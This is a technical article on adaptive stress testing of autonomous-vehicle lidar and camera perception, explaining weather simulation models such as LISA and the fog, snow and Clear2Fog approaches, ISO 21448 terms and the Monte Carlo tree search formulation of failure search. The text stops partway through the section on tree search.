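# Adaptive stress testing of lidar and camera perception under simulated weather and sensor disturbances

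## What is tested, and what counts as a failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely ways an automated system will fail. A search program runs the system in simulation many times, makes small changes to what the system senses on each run, and uses the results to choose the next changes. Each change is called a disturbance, and the software or vehicle being tested is called the system under test. A disturbance model generates the changes and assigns each one a probability, so the search can favor failures that occur in ordinary rain over those that require a rare downpour.

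In automated driving, the disturbances reach the car through its sensors. Raindrops can show up as false points in a laser scan, fog can hide a distant vehicle, and noise can appear in a camera image. These disturbances first affect the perception system, the software that turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects and their movements.

### Lidar and camera

A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor emits pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. The light covers the distance twice, so the range is R = ½cτ, where c is the speed of light and τ is the delay. An object 50 m away returns its echo after about a third of a microsecond, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured range by 15 cm. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) describes direct timing of short pulses as currently the most popular method. Other lidars infer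 the delay from the phase or frequency of a continuous beam. A scanning mechanism sweeps the beams across the scene. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity (the strength of the returned light), and the points together form a point cloud.

*Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives a power equation for pulsed lidar in which the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a surface at 100 m returns a hundredth of the light it would return at 10 m. Rain, fog and snow weaken the pulse further on the way out and back. The electronics register an echo only when it rises above a threshold, which Guo sets at five times the standard deviation of the background noise so that stray sunlight seldom triggers a detection. An echo that barely clears the threshold in dry air falls below it in rain, and the lidar records no point. Drops and flakes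 also reflect light back to the sensor. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) describes how some pulses therefore come back too early while others are lost in the atmosphere.

A camera records light from the scene as a dense grid of coloured pixels, which makes it good at telling a bus from a van. The pixels don't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from perspective, apparent size or several views. *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on detectors that combine cameras and lidar, notes that this inference remains weak for distant, half-hidden or plain-surfaced objects. Lidar measures depth accurately but returns few points from distant objects and gives little information about appearance, so developers often fit both sensors.

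### From a point cloud to the brakes

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) adapted AST to perception and tried it on a typical modular pipeline.

The detector takes the latest point cloud and draws a three-dimensional box around the car, with a position, a size and a heading. The tracker matches this box to earlier boxes of the same car and estimates the car's speed. In the system that Delecki and colleagues tested, the tracker uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that forecasts where the box should be next and corrects the forecast with each new detection. The trajectory predictor uses the tracker's output to predict a series of future positions for the car. A planner then chooses a path and speed that keep the automated vehicle clear of these positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

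A tracker can make up for a single missed detection by carrying its forecast forward, so the planner still receives a sound estimate. But Delecki and colleagues point out that a small detection error may also grow in later modules, so good results for each module alone do not guarantee good results for the whole system.

### One missed van

Take an invented case. An automated car travels at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, on a wet road. It needs 0.3 seconds to react and can brake at no more than 6 m/s². A broken-down van stands in its lane, and in dry weather the detector would report the van from 60 m away. If the first report comes at a distance R, the constant braking that stops the car just short of the van is

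a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

where v is the car's speed and t its reaction time. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a more general form of this relation to grade perception errors by the braking that they call for.

| Distance at first report | Necessary braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.8 m/s² | gentle stop |
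| 46 m | 2.3 m/s² | gentle stop |
| 30 m | 3.8 m/s² | hard stop |
| 18 m | 7.1 m/s² | collision at about 20 km/h |

The missed detection is harmless if rain hides the van for one second while the car approaches from 60 m to 46 m, but the car hits the van if rain hides it until they are 18 m apart.

A missed detection can also make the car brake unnecessarily. Suppose the detector loses a taxi driving straight ahead in the next lane for half a second. The tracker drops the taxi, then starts a new track from a few rain-thinned points and gets the heading wrong. The predictor then forecasts that the taxi will turn into the car's lane, and the car brakes hard in front of the traffic behind it. Delecki and colleagues found a similar case in recorded data, although there the simulated rain distorted the detections of the other vehicle, so that it appeared to be cutting in when it was pulling straight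 ahead. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) classifies speed and distance errors by their effect. It groups errors that make a safe situation look dangerous with false alarms, which can cause unwanted braking, and errors that make a dangerous situation look safe with missed objects.

A perception error is a mismatch between the software's output and the scene. Every miss in the example is a perception error, including the harmless one. A hazardous action is something the vehicle does, or fails to do, that could cause harm, such as braking for the taxi or not braking for the van. A perception-induced collision is a collision that correct perception would have prevented.

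That last definition depends on what would have happened with perfect detection. Suppose a lorry had hidden the van until the car was 18 m away. The car would have crashed at the same speed, but a perfect detector could not have prevented it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) works through such a case, also at 14 m/s, for a car whose planner limits braking to 4 m/s². With a stationary obstacle at 20 or 25 m, the car crashes whether or not the software detects it. At 30 m, detection would just have avoided the crash, so that miss is the worst of the three, although the obstacle is farthest away.

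Kaul and colleagues graded the errors of several perception systems on two public datasets of recorded drives, and between 65% and 93% fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. Those thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the team offers its measures for screening errors, without claiming that they replace a test in which the vehicle reacts. In one of the remaining errors, the software tracked a non-existent object for 19 seconds, roughly 25 m ahead of a car moving at 8 m/s.

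### Open loop and closed loop

The table above depends on the car moving towards the van, which a recorded drive cannot reproduce. The human driver in the recording saw the van and stopped, and each point cloud comes from wherever that driver had put the car. The software could therefore miss the van in every scan without causing a collision. This is an open-loop test, meaning that perception errors do not affect the vehicle's motion. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the vehicle according to the software's output and generates the next sensor data from its new position.

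Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, and they use real sensor data. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems in which one neural network maps sensor data to a driving path, these tests cannot measure how errors accumulate, how the vehicle interacts with other road users, or whether it can recover. Recovery is important for perception because a planner that gets a correct report half a second after a perception error may still undo its effects.

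Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses, because the sensor data are synthetic and the algorithms that control the other road users may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for driving software, compromises by having the other vehicles replay recorded paths while the simulator generates the test car's sensor data. The other vehicles move realistically but do not react to the test car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that safety-aware open-loop scores track closed-loop results better than simple distance errors do, but some systems still rank differently in the two kinds of test. The survey treats open-loop scores as proxy evidence.

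What can count as a failure depends on the type of test. Delecki and colleagues used recorded scenes, where a crash is impossible, so they defined failure by errors in the software's estimates: a lost track, an estimated position more than 2 m from the true one, or a predicted end point more than 15 m off. They add that in practice manufacturers and policy makers should set such limits. A closed-loop search can count a collision as a failure, but testers must then separate the crashes that correct perception would have prevented from the rest.

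### Functional insufficiency and triggering condition

A car can fail to detect a van even when every component works as designed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addresses such hazards in ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality". A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts.

The central concept in ISO 21448 is the functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit in technical performance, such as a sensor's limited range. A functional insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Both definitions also cover a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse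 by the driver. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstances that led to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception software.

In the invented van example, the insufficiency is a detector that performs poorly on sparse point clouds. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, by Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), calls rainfall a typical trigger condition and lists missed detections, false detections and localisation errors among its effects. But the car in the example may drive through most rain without trouble. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which applies the ISO terms to automated driving, counts the missed object itself as part of the triggering condition, along with contributing conditions such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.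 On that reading, the triggering condition is a van of a certain shape and reflectivity, at a certain distance, in rain of a certain intensity.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. A search that is free to change any pixel in a camera image can produce patterns that only a deliberate attacker would create. Such a pattern may expose a real weakness in the detector, but it belongs under another standard and does not show how the detector performs in simulated weather.

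### Testing a black box

Detectors are large neural networks, and nobody can find their weaknesses just by inspecting their design. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex for explicit reasoning. The tester supplies inputs and observes outputs. White-box methods use the system's internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Engineers have done this for small neural networks by analysing the weights, but networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs.

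Corso and colleagues distinguish three testing tasks. Falsification searches for any sequence of disturbances that leads to a violation of the safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the sequence with the highest probability density under the disturbance model among all those that lead to a violation. Failure probability estimation estimates how often a sequence drawn at random from that model would lead to one. AST performs most-likely failure analysis, so it yields an example of a failure but no failure rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches of this kind tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

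A tester could instead draw disturbances at random, but if one run in a million fails, they would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Delecki and colleagues used random search as a baseline, with up to 2,000 runs per scene, and it took about an hour for each 20-second scene on a desktop computer. At that rate, three million runs would take about two months for one scene. Trying every sequence of disturbances is also impractical, because a choice of three rain rates at each of 40 steps gives about 10¹⁹ sequences. AST reduces the number of runs needed by using the scores of earlier runs to choose later ones. If it finds no failures, the tester can be more confident in the system but has no proof that it is safe.

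The value of a failure found this way depends partly on whether the disturbances are realistic. The search judges which failures are most likely using the disturbance model, so a model that gives high probability to unrealistic rain will lead it to unrealistic failures. Dreissig and colleagues consider the realism of simulated weather hard to assess. Some developers compare simulated weather with measurements from weather chambers. Others accept it if training on it improves a detector's results in real weather. This is weaker evidence, because varied training data may improve a detector even if they look little like rain.

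The other question is whether the same conditions would make the same software fail with a real sensor on a real road, and whether the vehicle would then do anything dangerous. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that a condition can set off the reaction in question. Conditions that have caused a failure only in simulation have that status until someone tests them by other means.

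## How rain, fog, snow and sensor noise are computed

Most lidar weather models start from a scan recorded in clear air and calculate what the same sensor would have recorded in rain, fog or snow. The cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the original labels still hold, and a tester can simulate many kinds of weather on one scene. Bad weather removes points, adds false ones and changes the intensity of the reflected light, as *LiDAR Weather Simulation* (2022) describes. Physical models calculate these effects by comparing an object's weakened echo with the echoes from drops and flakes to determine which one, if any, the lidar would register.

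### How drops weaken a beam

Light fades exponentially as it passes through rain or fog. If a pulse leaves the sensor with intensity I₀, the Beer–Lambert law gives its intensity after a distance R as

I = I₀ e^(−αR),

where α is the extinction coefficient, the rate of loss per metre. An echo makes the trip twice, so the factor for lidar is e^(−2αR).

The coefficient adds up the effect of every drop in a unit volume of air:

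α = (π/4) ∫ D² Q(D) N(D) dD.

N(D) is the number of drops of diameter D, and (π/4)D² is the area of the disc a drop presents to the beam. Q(D), the extinction efficiency, is the ratio of the light the drop removes to the light that falls on this disc. Mie theory, an exact solution of Maxwell's equations for light striking a sphere, gives Q. For drops much larger than the wavelength, Q is close to 2, because diffraction at the edge deflects about as much light as the disc blocks. Most raindrops are in this range, since a 1 mm drop is about a thousand times larger than the 905 nm wavelength of a typical automotive lidar.

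Rain models often use the Marshall–Palmer distribution for N(D), in which the number of drops decreases exponentially with diameter. The decrease is slower at higher rain rates, so heavy rain contains more large drops. The tester's choice of rain rate and wavelength then determines α.

### LISA's rain

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, turned this theory into an algorithm that takes a clear-weather point cloud and a rain rate in millimetres per hour. Delecki and colleagues later used LISA to simulate rain in their search.

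The algorithm works through the scan point by point. It first computes the power of the object's echo,

P₀ = ρ e^(−2αR) / R²,

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, between 0 and 1, and R is its range. The units are arbitrary because LISA only compares powers with one another. The detection threshold is

P_min = 0.9 / R_max²,

the power that a surface of reflectivity 0.9 would return from the lidar's maximum range in clear air. For KITTI, a widely used public dataset of recorded drives, Kilic and colleagues took a maximum range of 120 m from the sensor's specification.

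Small drops enter the calculation only through α, because a single one reflects too little light to look like an object. LISA also simulates drops wider than 50 micrometres individually. It first computes the volume of air that the beam fills between the sensor and the object. The beam spreads by 3 milliradians, so at 50 m it is 15 cm wide and has filled about 0.3 m³. The size distribution gives the expected number of large drops in that volume, which LISA rounds up or down at random. It then gives each drop a random diameter and distance.

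A widening beam holds more air far away than close by, so most of the drops belong near the object. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, the distance r = R u^(1/3) has the right distribution, with seven eighths of the drops in the far half of the beam. (The paper prints the exponent as −1/3, which would put the drops behind the object, but the quadratic profile it describes needs +1/3.)

The echo of a drop of diameter D at distance r has power

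P_drop = ρ_drop e^(−2αr) / r² × min((D/w)², 1),

where w is the width of the beam at that distance and ρ_drop is the reflectivity of water, about 2% for light that hits the surface head-on. LISA keeps only the strongest of these echoes and compares it with P₀ and P_min. There are three possible outcomes:

- If both echoes are below the threshold, the point is lost.
- If the drop's echo is stronger than the object's, the point moves along the beam to the drop's distance.
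- Otherwise the point stays, with a lower intensity and a small random error in its range.

The range error comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

σ = ΔR / √(2 SNR).

ΔR is the sensor's range accuracy, which Kilic and colleagues set to 9 cm, and SNR is the point's signal-to-noise ratio. Their description suggests that the SNR is the echo's power divided by P_min. If so, the standard deviation is 6.4 cm for a point at the threshold and 3.2 cm for an echo four times stronger.

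Only a drop near the sensor can return a stronger echo than an object. A drop 2 mm across and 2 m from the sensor, where the beam is 6 mm wide, covers a ninth of the beam, so its power is 0.02 × (1/9) / 2², or about 0.00055. In rain of 40 mm/h, a surface of reflectivity 0.5 at 50 m returns only about 0.00014, so LISA moves the point to the drop. At 10 m the same drop's echo would be more than 600 times weaker, because the drop's share of the beam and the power returned for a given share both fall with the square of the distance. LISA's false points therefore gather around the sensor.

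Kilic and colleagues treated the pulse as infinitely short, so that each drop gives a separate echo. In a real lidar, the echoes of several drops can overlap and add up to a false point that no single drop would cause.

Other rain models count the rays that hit drops instead of comparing powers as LISA does. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) fills the sensor's field of view with simulated spherical drops, traces many rays for each beam and calculates the share that hit a drop. It uses this share to decide which points to change. If a single drop catches enough of the rays, the simulation moves the point to that drop. Otherwise, it deletes the point.

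### Heavy rain at 50 metres

Kilic and colleagues checked their Mie calculation against a simpler rule,

α = 1.45 × (rain rate)^0.64 dB/km,

with the rain rate in mm/h. LISA does not use the rule, but it allows the arithmetic to be done by hand. At 40 mm/h, which is a downpour, it gives 15.4 dB/km. Dividing by 4,343 converts this to 0.0035 per metre. An object at 50 m then returns e^(−2 × 0.0035 × 50), or about 70%, of its clear-weather power.

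The table combines the rule with LISA's threshold for a lidar with a maximum range of 120 m.

| Rain rate | α per metre | Power returned from 50 m | Reflectivity needed at 50 m | Range at which a surface of reflectivity 0.9 disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% | 0.16 | 120 m |
| 2 mm/h | 0.0005 | 95% | 0.16 | 113 m |
| 10 mm/h | 0.0015 | 86% | 0.18 | 103 m |
| 40 mm/h | 0.0035 | 70% | 0.22 | 88 m |
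| 100 mm/h | 0.0064 | 53% | 0.30 | 75 m |

At 50 m, rain of 40 mm/h hides only the darkest detectable surfaces, those with a reflectivity between 0.16 and 0.22, but it cuts the sensor's maximum range by more than a quarter. The rule for α is approximate, falling within 25% of the observed extinction in earlier measurements. An error of that size at 40 mm/h would put the power returned from 50 m anywhere between 64% and 77% of its clear-air value.

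In clear air (the first row of the table), a surface at 50 m needs a reflectivity of 0.16 to pass the threshold, and one at 100 m needs 0.63. A recorded scan may contain weaker points than these, which the sensor evidently detected. The algorithm as printed would delete them even without rain, because it applies the threshold at every rain rate. It would also add range noise to the remaining points, although a real scan already contains the sensor's own noise.

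The threshold may therefore cause some of the damage that a tester attributes to simulated rain. That could be one reason detectors lost more accuracy in LISA's rain than in real rain from the same dataset, although the two sets of scenes also differed in other ways. A tester can check an implementation by running it at a rain rate of zero and counting the points that disappear.

LISA treats recorded intensities as reflectivities, but manufacturers process the intensities before the user sees them. According to Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, the Velodyne HDL-64E adjusts its gain by an undisclosed method and rescales its intensities to fill the range from 0 to 255 at every time step. The same surface could therefore have a different apparent reflectivity from one scan to the next.

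### Fog

Fog drops are far smaller than raindrops. For a given mass of water, the total area of the drops is inversely proportional to their diameter, so fog can block more light than a downpour while containing much less water. Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility V, the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so α ≈ 3/V. Fog with a visibility of 150 m has an α of 0.02 per metre, more than five times that of rain at 40 mm/h. An object at 50 m returns about 14% of its clear-weather power in this fog, and about 0.25% when visibility falls to 50 m.

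LISA has a separate, shorter algorithm for fog. Kilic and colleagues reasoned that fog droplets are too small and numerous to matter individually, so this algorithm places no random drops in the beam. It computes α from a droplet size distribution with a fixed shape for each type of fog, dims every point accordingly and deletes the points that fall below the threshold. It adds range noise to the remaining points and creates no false ones.

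Real fog does create false points. Each droplet returns very little light, but a laser pulse is several metres long and illuminates a great many droplets at once. Hahner and colleagues therefore modelled the fog as a second target spread out along the beam. The object's own echo is the clear-weather echo multiplied by e^(−2αR₀), where R₀ is the distance to the object. The echo of the fog, as a function of the distance R that the lidar would report, is

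P_fog(R) = C β ∫ sin²(πt/2τ) × e^(−2αr) ξ(r) / r² dt, with r = R − ct/2.

The integral runs over the duration of the pulse, from 0 to 2τ, and counts only the fog in front of the object. The sine term is the shape of the pulse, and τ is its width at half power, which Hahner and colleagues assumed to be 20 nanoseconds. The constant C combines the emitted power with the properties of the optics. The backscattering coefficient β is the share of light that the fog scatters back, and they set it to 0.046/V. The function ξ accounts for the gap between the laser and the receiver, which puts fog directly in front of the sensor outside the receiver's view. The laser beam and the receiver's view overlap fully by about 2 m. Beyond that, the echo fades with distance, so it peaks close to the sensor.

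The algorithm calculates the fog's echo in steps of 10 cm and finds its peak. If the peak is stronger than the object's weakened echo, the algorithm moves the point to the peak's distance multiplied by a random factor between one half and two. Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the car. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place with a lower intensity. As printed, the algorithm deletes no points.

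To find the emitted power, the algorithm works backwards from each point's recorded intensity and assumes the same reflectivity for every surface. The recorded intensity therefore scales the echoes from the surface and the fog equally, and cancels out when the algorithm compares them. In a given fog, whether a point moves depends only on its distance, so a bright road sign and a black car vanish at the same range. In LISA's fog, the sign would remain visible at a greater range than the car.

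LISA's fog model removes points and adds no false ones, while the model of Hahner and colleagues turns distant points into false ones and keeps the total number the same. A detector that handles missing points but mistakes false points for an obstacle could pass a test with LISA's fog and fail with the other.

Hahner and colleagues chose the assumed reflectivity by hand so that the simulated intensities would resemble those in real foggy scans, then rescaled the results to the sensor's full range. They also assumed uniform fog density.

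### Snow and wet ground

LISA simulates snow with the same steps as rain but a different particle size distribution. Every point loses power according to its distance, whether or not a flake lies in its path. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) objected in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* that snowflakes are large and sparse, so some beams hit them and others pass between them.

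The snow model scatters flakes at random around the sensor, in a separate flat layer for each of the lidar's lasers. The flakes are opaque spheres that may not overlap, and their number depends on the snowfall rate, which is typically at most 2.5 mm/h. For each beam, the algorithm finds the flakes in its path and calculates what share of the beam's angle each one blocks, allowing for near flakes that hide farther ones. A flake that blocks a tenth of the beam reduces the object's echo by a tenth. A beam that meets no flakes keeps its original point.

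The algorithm then adds up the echoes of the flakes and the object. With a half-power pulse width of 10 nanoseconds, echoes less than about 3 m apart overlap, and two flakes close together can produce a higher peak than either would alone. The lidar reports the highest peak, so if that peak comes from the snow, the point moves to the distance of that peak. LISA would miss these combined peaks because it considers only the strongest single particle. LISA also draws new particles for every point, whereas in the snow model of Hahner and colleagues neighbouring beams of the same laser can hit the same flake.

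Hahner and colleagues use a pulse width of 20 nanoseconds in their fog model and 10 in their snow model, although both models simulate scans from Velodyne's 64-laser sensors. A longer pulse collects light from a greater depth of fog, so this choice affects how soon the return from fog becomes stronger than the return from a real object.

Snowfall often leaves a film of water on the road, and Hahner and colleagues model this with a separate algorithm. A wet road reflects some of the light forwards, away from the lidar. The algorithm fits a plane to the scan to find the ground points and estimates each point's dry reflectivity from its intensity and the angle of the beam. It then calculates how much light would return through a thin layer of water. Water at least 1.2 mm deep fills the road's texture and gives the full wet effect, while shallower water gives a mixture of wet and dry.

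The algorithm deletes a point if its new intensity falls below the noise floor. It estimates the noise floor from the intensities in the recordings, whereas LISA derives its threshold from the maximum range on a data sheet. In their recordings, Hahner and colleagues found that wet ground was the main cause of lost points on the road surface.

### Camera images

A camera in fog receives less light from the scene and more light from the fog. The standard equation, known as Koschmieder's law, has a term for each effect:

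I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = e^(−αd).

J is the colour of a pixel in the clear image, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and A is the airlight, the daylight that the fog scatters into the camera. For example, a dark car with a brightness of 0.1 is seen against a road with a brightness of 0.4. Both are 50 m away, in fog with a visibility of 150 m and an airlight of 0.75. Then t is 0.37, so the car's brightness becomes 0.51 and the road's becomes 0.62. The difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.11. Farther away, both approach the colour of the fog.

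A raindrop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 m/s, so in an exposure of a hundredth of a second it travels about 6.5 cm and leaves a bright streak in the image. The car's motion slants the streak. Distant drops are too small to see individually and merge into a thin veil like fog. *Physics Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) presents a method for adding such rain to clear photographs at a chosen rainfall rate, from 5 mm/h to more than 300 mm/h.

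Unlike a falling drop, a drop on the lens bends the light behind it into a blurred, distorted patch that can stay in the same part of the image for many frames. A simulator that redraws lens drops at random in every frame would give the tracker a chance to recover that it would not have on the road.

Glare comes from a low sun, headlights or reflections on a wet road. Some of the light scatters inside the lens and brightens pixels that should be dark, which lowers the contrast. Where the total light exceeds what the sensor can record, the pixel turns white and loses detail. Simulators model blur as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. For motion blur, these pixels lie along a line that gets longer with the exposure time and the speed at which the image moves across the sensor.

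Pixel noise has two main sources. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that expects 100 of them typically varies by about 10, while one that expects 10,000 varies by about 100. The electronics add noise that does not depend on the light. Noise is therefore larger relative to the signal in dark scenes. Many tests use a simpler model that adds independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every pixel. This makes the log-likelihood easy to compute, because each pixel's change n contributes −n²/(2σ²) plus a constant.

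But that formula does not depend on where the changes are. A hundred pixels that each change by σ have the same likelihood whether they are scattered over the image or arranged in a pattern that fools the detector, and the same likelihood as a single pixel that changes by 10σ. A pattern can therefore have a high likelihood under this model without being realistic.

### One weather for both sensors

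A test of a system that uses both lidar and cameras must simulate the same weather for both sensors. If fog occurs in one scene in a hundred and a tester samples it independently for each sensor, the disturbance model gives fog in both sensors a probability of one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times too low. It also gives a foggy lidar scan with a perfectly clear image a probability of almost one in a hundred, although this combination hardly ever occurs. A search for likely failures would then favor this unrealistic combination. A single weather variable that controls both sensors avoids the problem, while pixel noise and other faults that arise inside one sensor can remain independent.

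Mohamed and Huang (2026) built a pipeline of this kind, Clear2Fog, in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. The user chooses a visibility V, and the pipeline sets α to 3/V for both the image and the point cloud. For the lidar, it uses the fog algorithm of Hahner and colleagues. At a visibility of 150 m, an object 50 m away keeps 37% of its contrast in the image and 14% of its echo strength in the scan. The echo loses more because the lidar's light crosses the fog twice.

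Adding fog to an image requires a distance for every pixel, but a lidar scan has none for the sky. When Mohamed and Huang used a neural network to fill in the gaps in a scan, the network placed the sky at 40 to 50 m, which would leave it clear above a foggy street. Clear2Fog instead uses a network called Depth Pro to estimate distances from the image alone. Depth Pro puts the sky more than 1,000 m away, where fog hides everything.

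Clear2Fog takes the airlight from pixels beyond 1,000 m so that it does not pick up the colour of a nearby white building. A clear sky is blue, but fog scatters all colours about equally and looks grey, so the pipeline keeps only the brightness of the sampled pixel and uses the same value for red, green and blue. It limits this value to a range that Mohamed and Huang derived from more than 2,000 real foggy photographs. Volunteers chose its images over those of an earlier method in 93% of 440 comparisons, but detectors pre-trained on the two kinds of image performed about equally well in real fog.

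The two sensors still do not match perfectly. The lidar fog uses measured distances and the camera fog uses estimated ones, which were off by about 15% on average when Mohamed and Huang checked them on KITTI. At 50 m and a visibility of 150 m, an error of that size changes the amount of scene light in a pixel by about 14%. Mohamed and Huang also report occasional errors around transparent surfaces and fine detail. The shadows in the original photograph remain sharp, whereas real fog softens them.

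### What the models leave out

The table shows which effects each model covers.

| Model | False points | Lost points | Wet road | Spray | Dirty or icy sensor cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, rain and snow | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| LISA, fog | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Hahner and colleagues, fog | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Hahner and colleagues, snow | yes | on wet ground only | yes, as a separate step | no | no |
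| Clear2Fog, lidar | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Clear2Fog, camera | does not apply | does not apply | no | no | no |

Spray is the water that tyres throw up from a wet road. It moves with the vehicle, so it can hide the car ahead even when the rain is light or has stopped. A model that uses only the rain rate cannot simulate it. Dreissig and colleagues list separate spray models, including one that places the water in clusters, as its developers observed in experiments, and a slower one that uses a physics engine. To test a car behind a lorry on a wet motorway, a tester would have to combine one of these with a rain model.

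None of the lidar models can add a point to a beam that returned none, because each model loops over the points in the original scan. A beam that went into open sky, for example, left no point to move. Hahner and colleagues observed that fog causes the most false points where no solid object stands at a moderate distance, so this omission affects the directions where real fog is most visible to the sensor.

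Kilic and colleagues calculated Q for 905 nm, but some lidars use 1,550 nm, and rain affects the two types differently. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) shows scans from both types on the same drive in heavy rain. The 905 nm lidar recorded scattered false points from drops and splashes. The 1,550 nm lidar lost many points and much of its intensity, because water absorbs more light at that wavelength, and its false points formed clusters close to the sensor. A tester would have to recalculate the extinction for a 1,550 nm sensor, and LISA would still not simulate the splashes.

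A dirty cover would need a different kind of model. Rain weakens distant echoes more than near ones, but mud on the cover weakens every echo that passes through it by the same fraction, regardless of distance. The loss affects one part of the view and lasts until someone cleans the sensor. Unlike weather, it also tends to affect one sensor at a time, so a tester would have to simulate it separately for the lidar and the camera.

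## How adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures

AST began in aviation. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and four co-authors used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2018) gives the full account. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so the testers could not read its internal state. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, with probabilities from a statistical model of American radar data.

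The search found such a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Some of the failures were of little use. In several, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another that was about to pass it. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early alerts that warn real pilots of nearby traffic. Other failures were useful. In one, the system instructed all three aircraft in an encounter to follow the same climb rate, and its developers recognised a known fault in the way it coordinates aircraft in pairs.

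### Four functions and a reward

The search program needs very little access to the system under test. Delecki and colleagues, who named their version for perception systems Perception AST (PAST), use a simulator with four functions:

- Initialize returns the scene to its start and clears the perception system's memory.
- Step takes an action a, draws a disturbance, passes the altered sensor data to the perception system and returns the likelihood of the disturbance.
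- IsTerminal returns true if the scene has ended.
- IsFailure returns true if the system has failed, for example because the tracker has lost a car.

The task is to find the actions a₁, …, a_T that make the product

p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_T)

as large as possible, on the condition that the run ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a run, so AST takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The reward at each step depends on the state of the run:

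| State of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system has failed | 0 |
| The scene continues without a failure | log p(a) |
| The scene has ended without a failure | −L − w·d |

L is a large penalty, d measures how close the run came to a failure, and w is the weight on d. In a test with a pedestrian at a crossing, d can be the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term is optional, and PAST omits it.

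A run that ends in failure therefore scores the log-likelihood of its disturbances, and any other run has the penalty subtracted from that score. If L is large enough, even a very unlikely failure scores higher than the most likely run without one. Among failures, the more likely one scores higher. The severity of a failure does not affect its score, so with a 2 m limit on position error, an error of 2.1 m counts the same as one of 20 m.

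When the disturbances are continuous, such as noise, p is a probability density. Lee and colleagues report densities such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for their encounters. These values can be used to rank encounters by relative likelihood, but they are not the probabilities that the encounters will happen.

A run stops as soon as the system fails, so later steps add no penalty to its score, which gives short sequences an advantage. In the aircraft-taxi tests in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), a sequence of 11 steps with strong image disturbance scored as more likely than one of 26 steps with weaker disturbance.

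### Random seeds as actions

Simulating rain with LISA takes many thousands of random numbers per scan, too many to search over directly. Lee and colleagues instead had the search choose only a seed, the integer that starts a computer's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same random numbers, and so the same rain. The simulator turns the seed into a disturbance and returns that disturbance's likelihood.

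The program can also return to any earlier situation by restarting the simulation and repeating the seeds that led there, so the simulator does not have to save or reveal its state. An engineer can reproduce a reported failure in the same way.

The drawback of searching over seeds is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. Seed 41 may give a scan that almost makes the detector fail while seed 42 gives a harmless one, so the search cannot improve a promising disturbance by changing it slightly and can only draw another. Because a random seed gives a random draw from the disturbance model, the search also mostly tries ordinary disturbances.

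### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS builds a tree from the runs it has simulated. The root is the start of the scene, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that a sequence of seeds leads to, including the tracker's internal state. Each iteration simulates the scene once from the root.

In the selection stage, the run passes through nodes that are already in the tree. At each node s, the algorithm takes the seed a with the highest value of

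Q(s,a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)).

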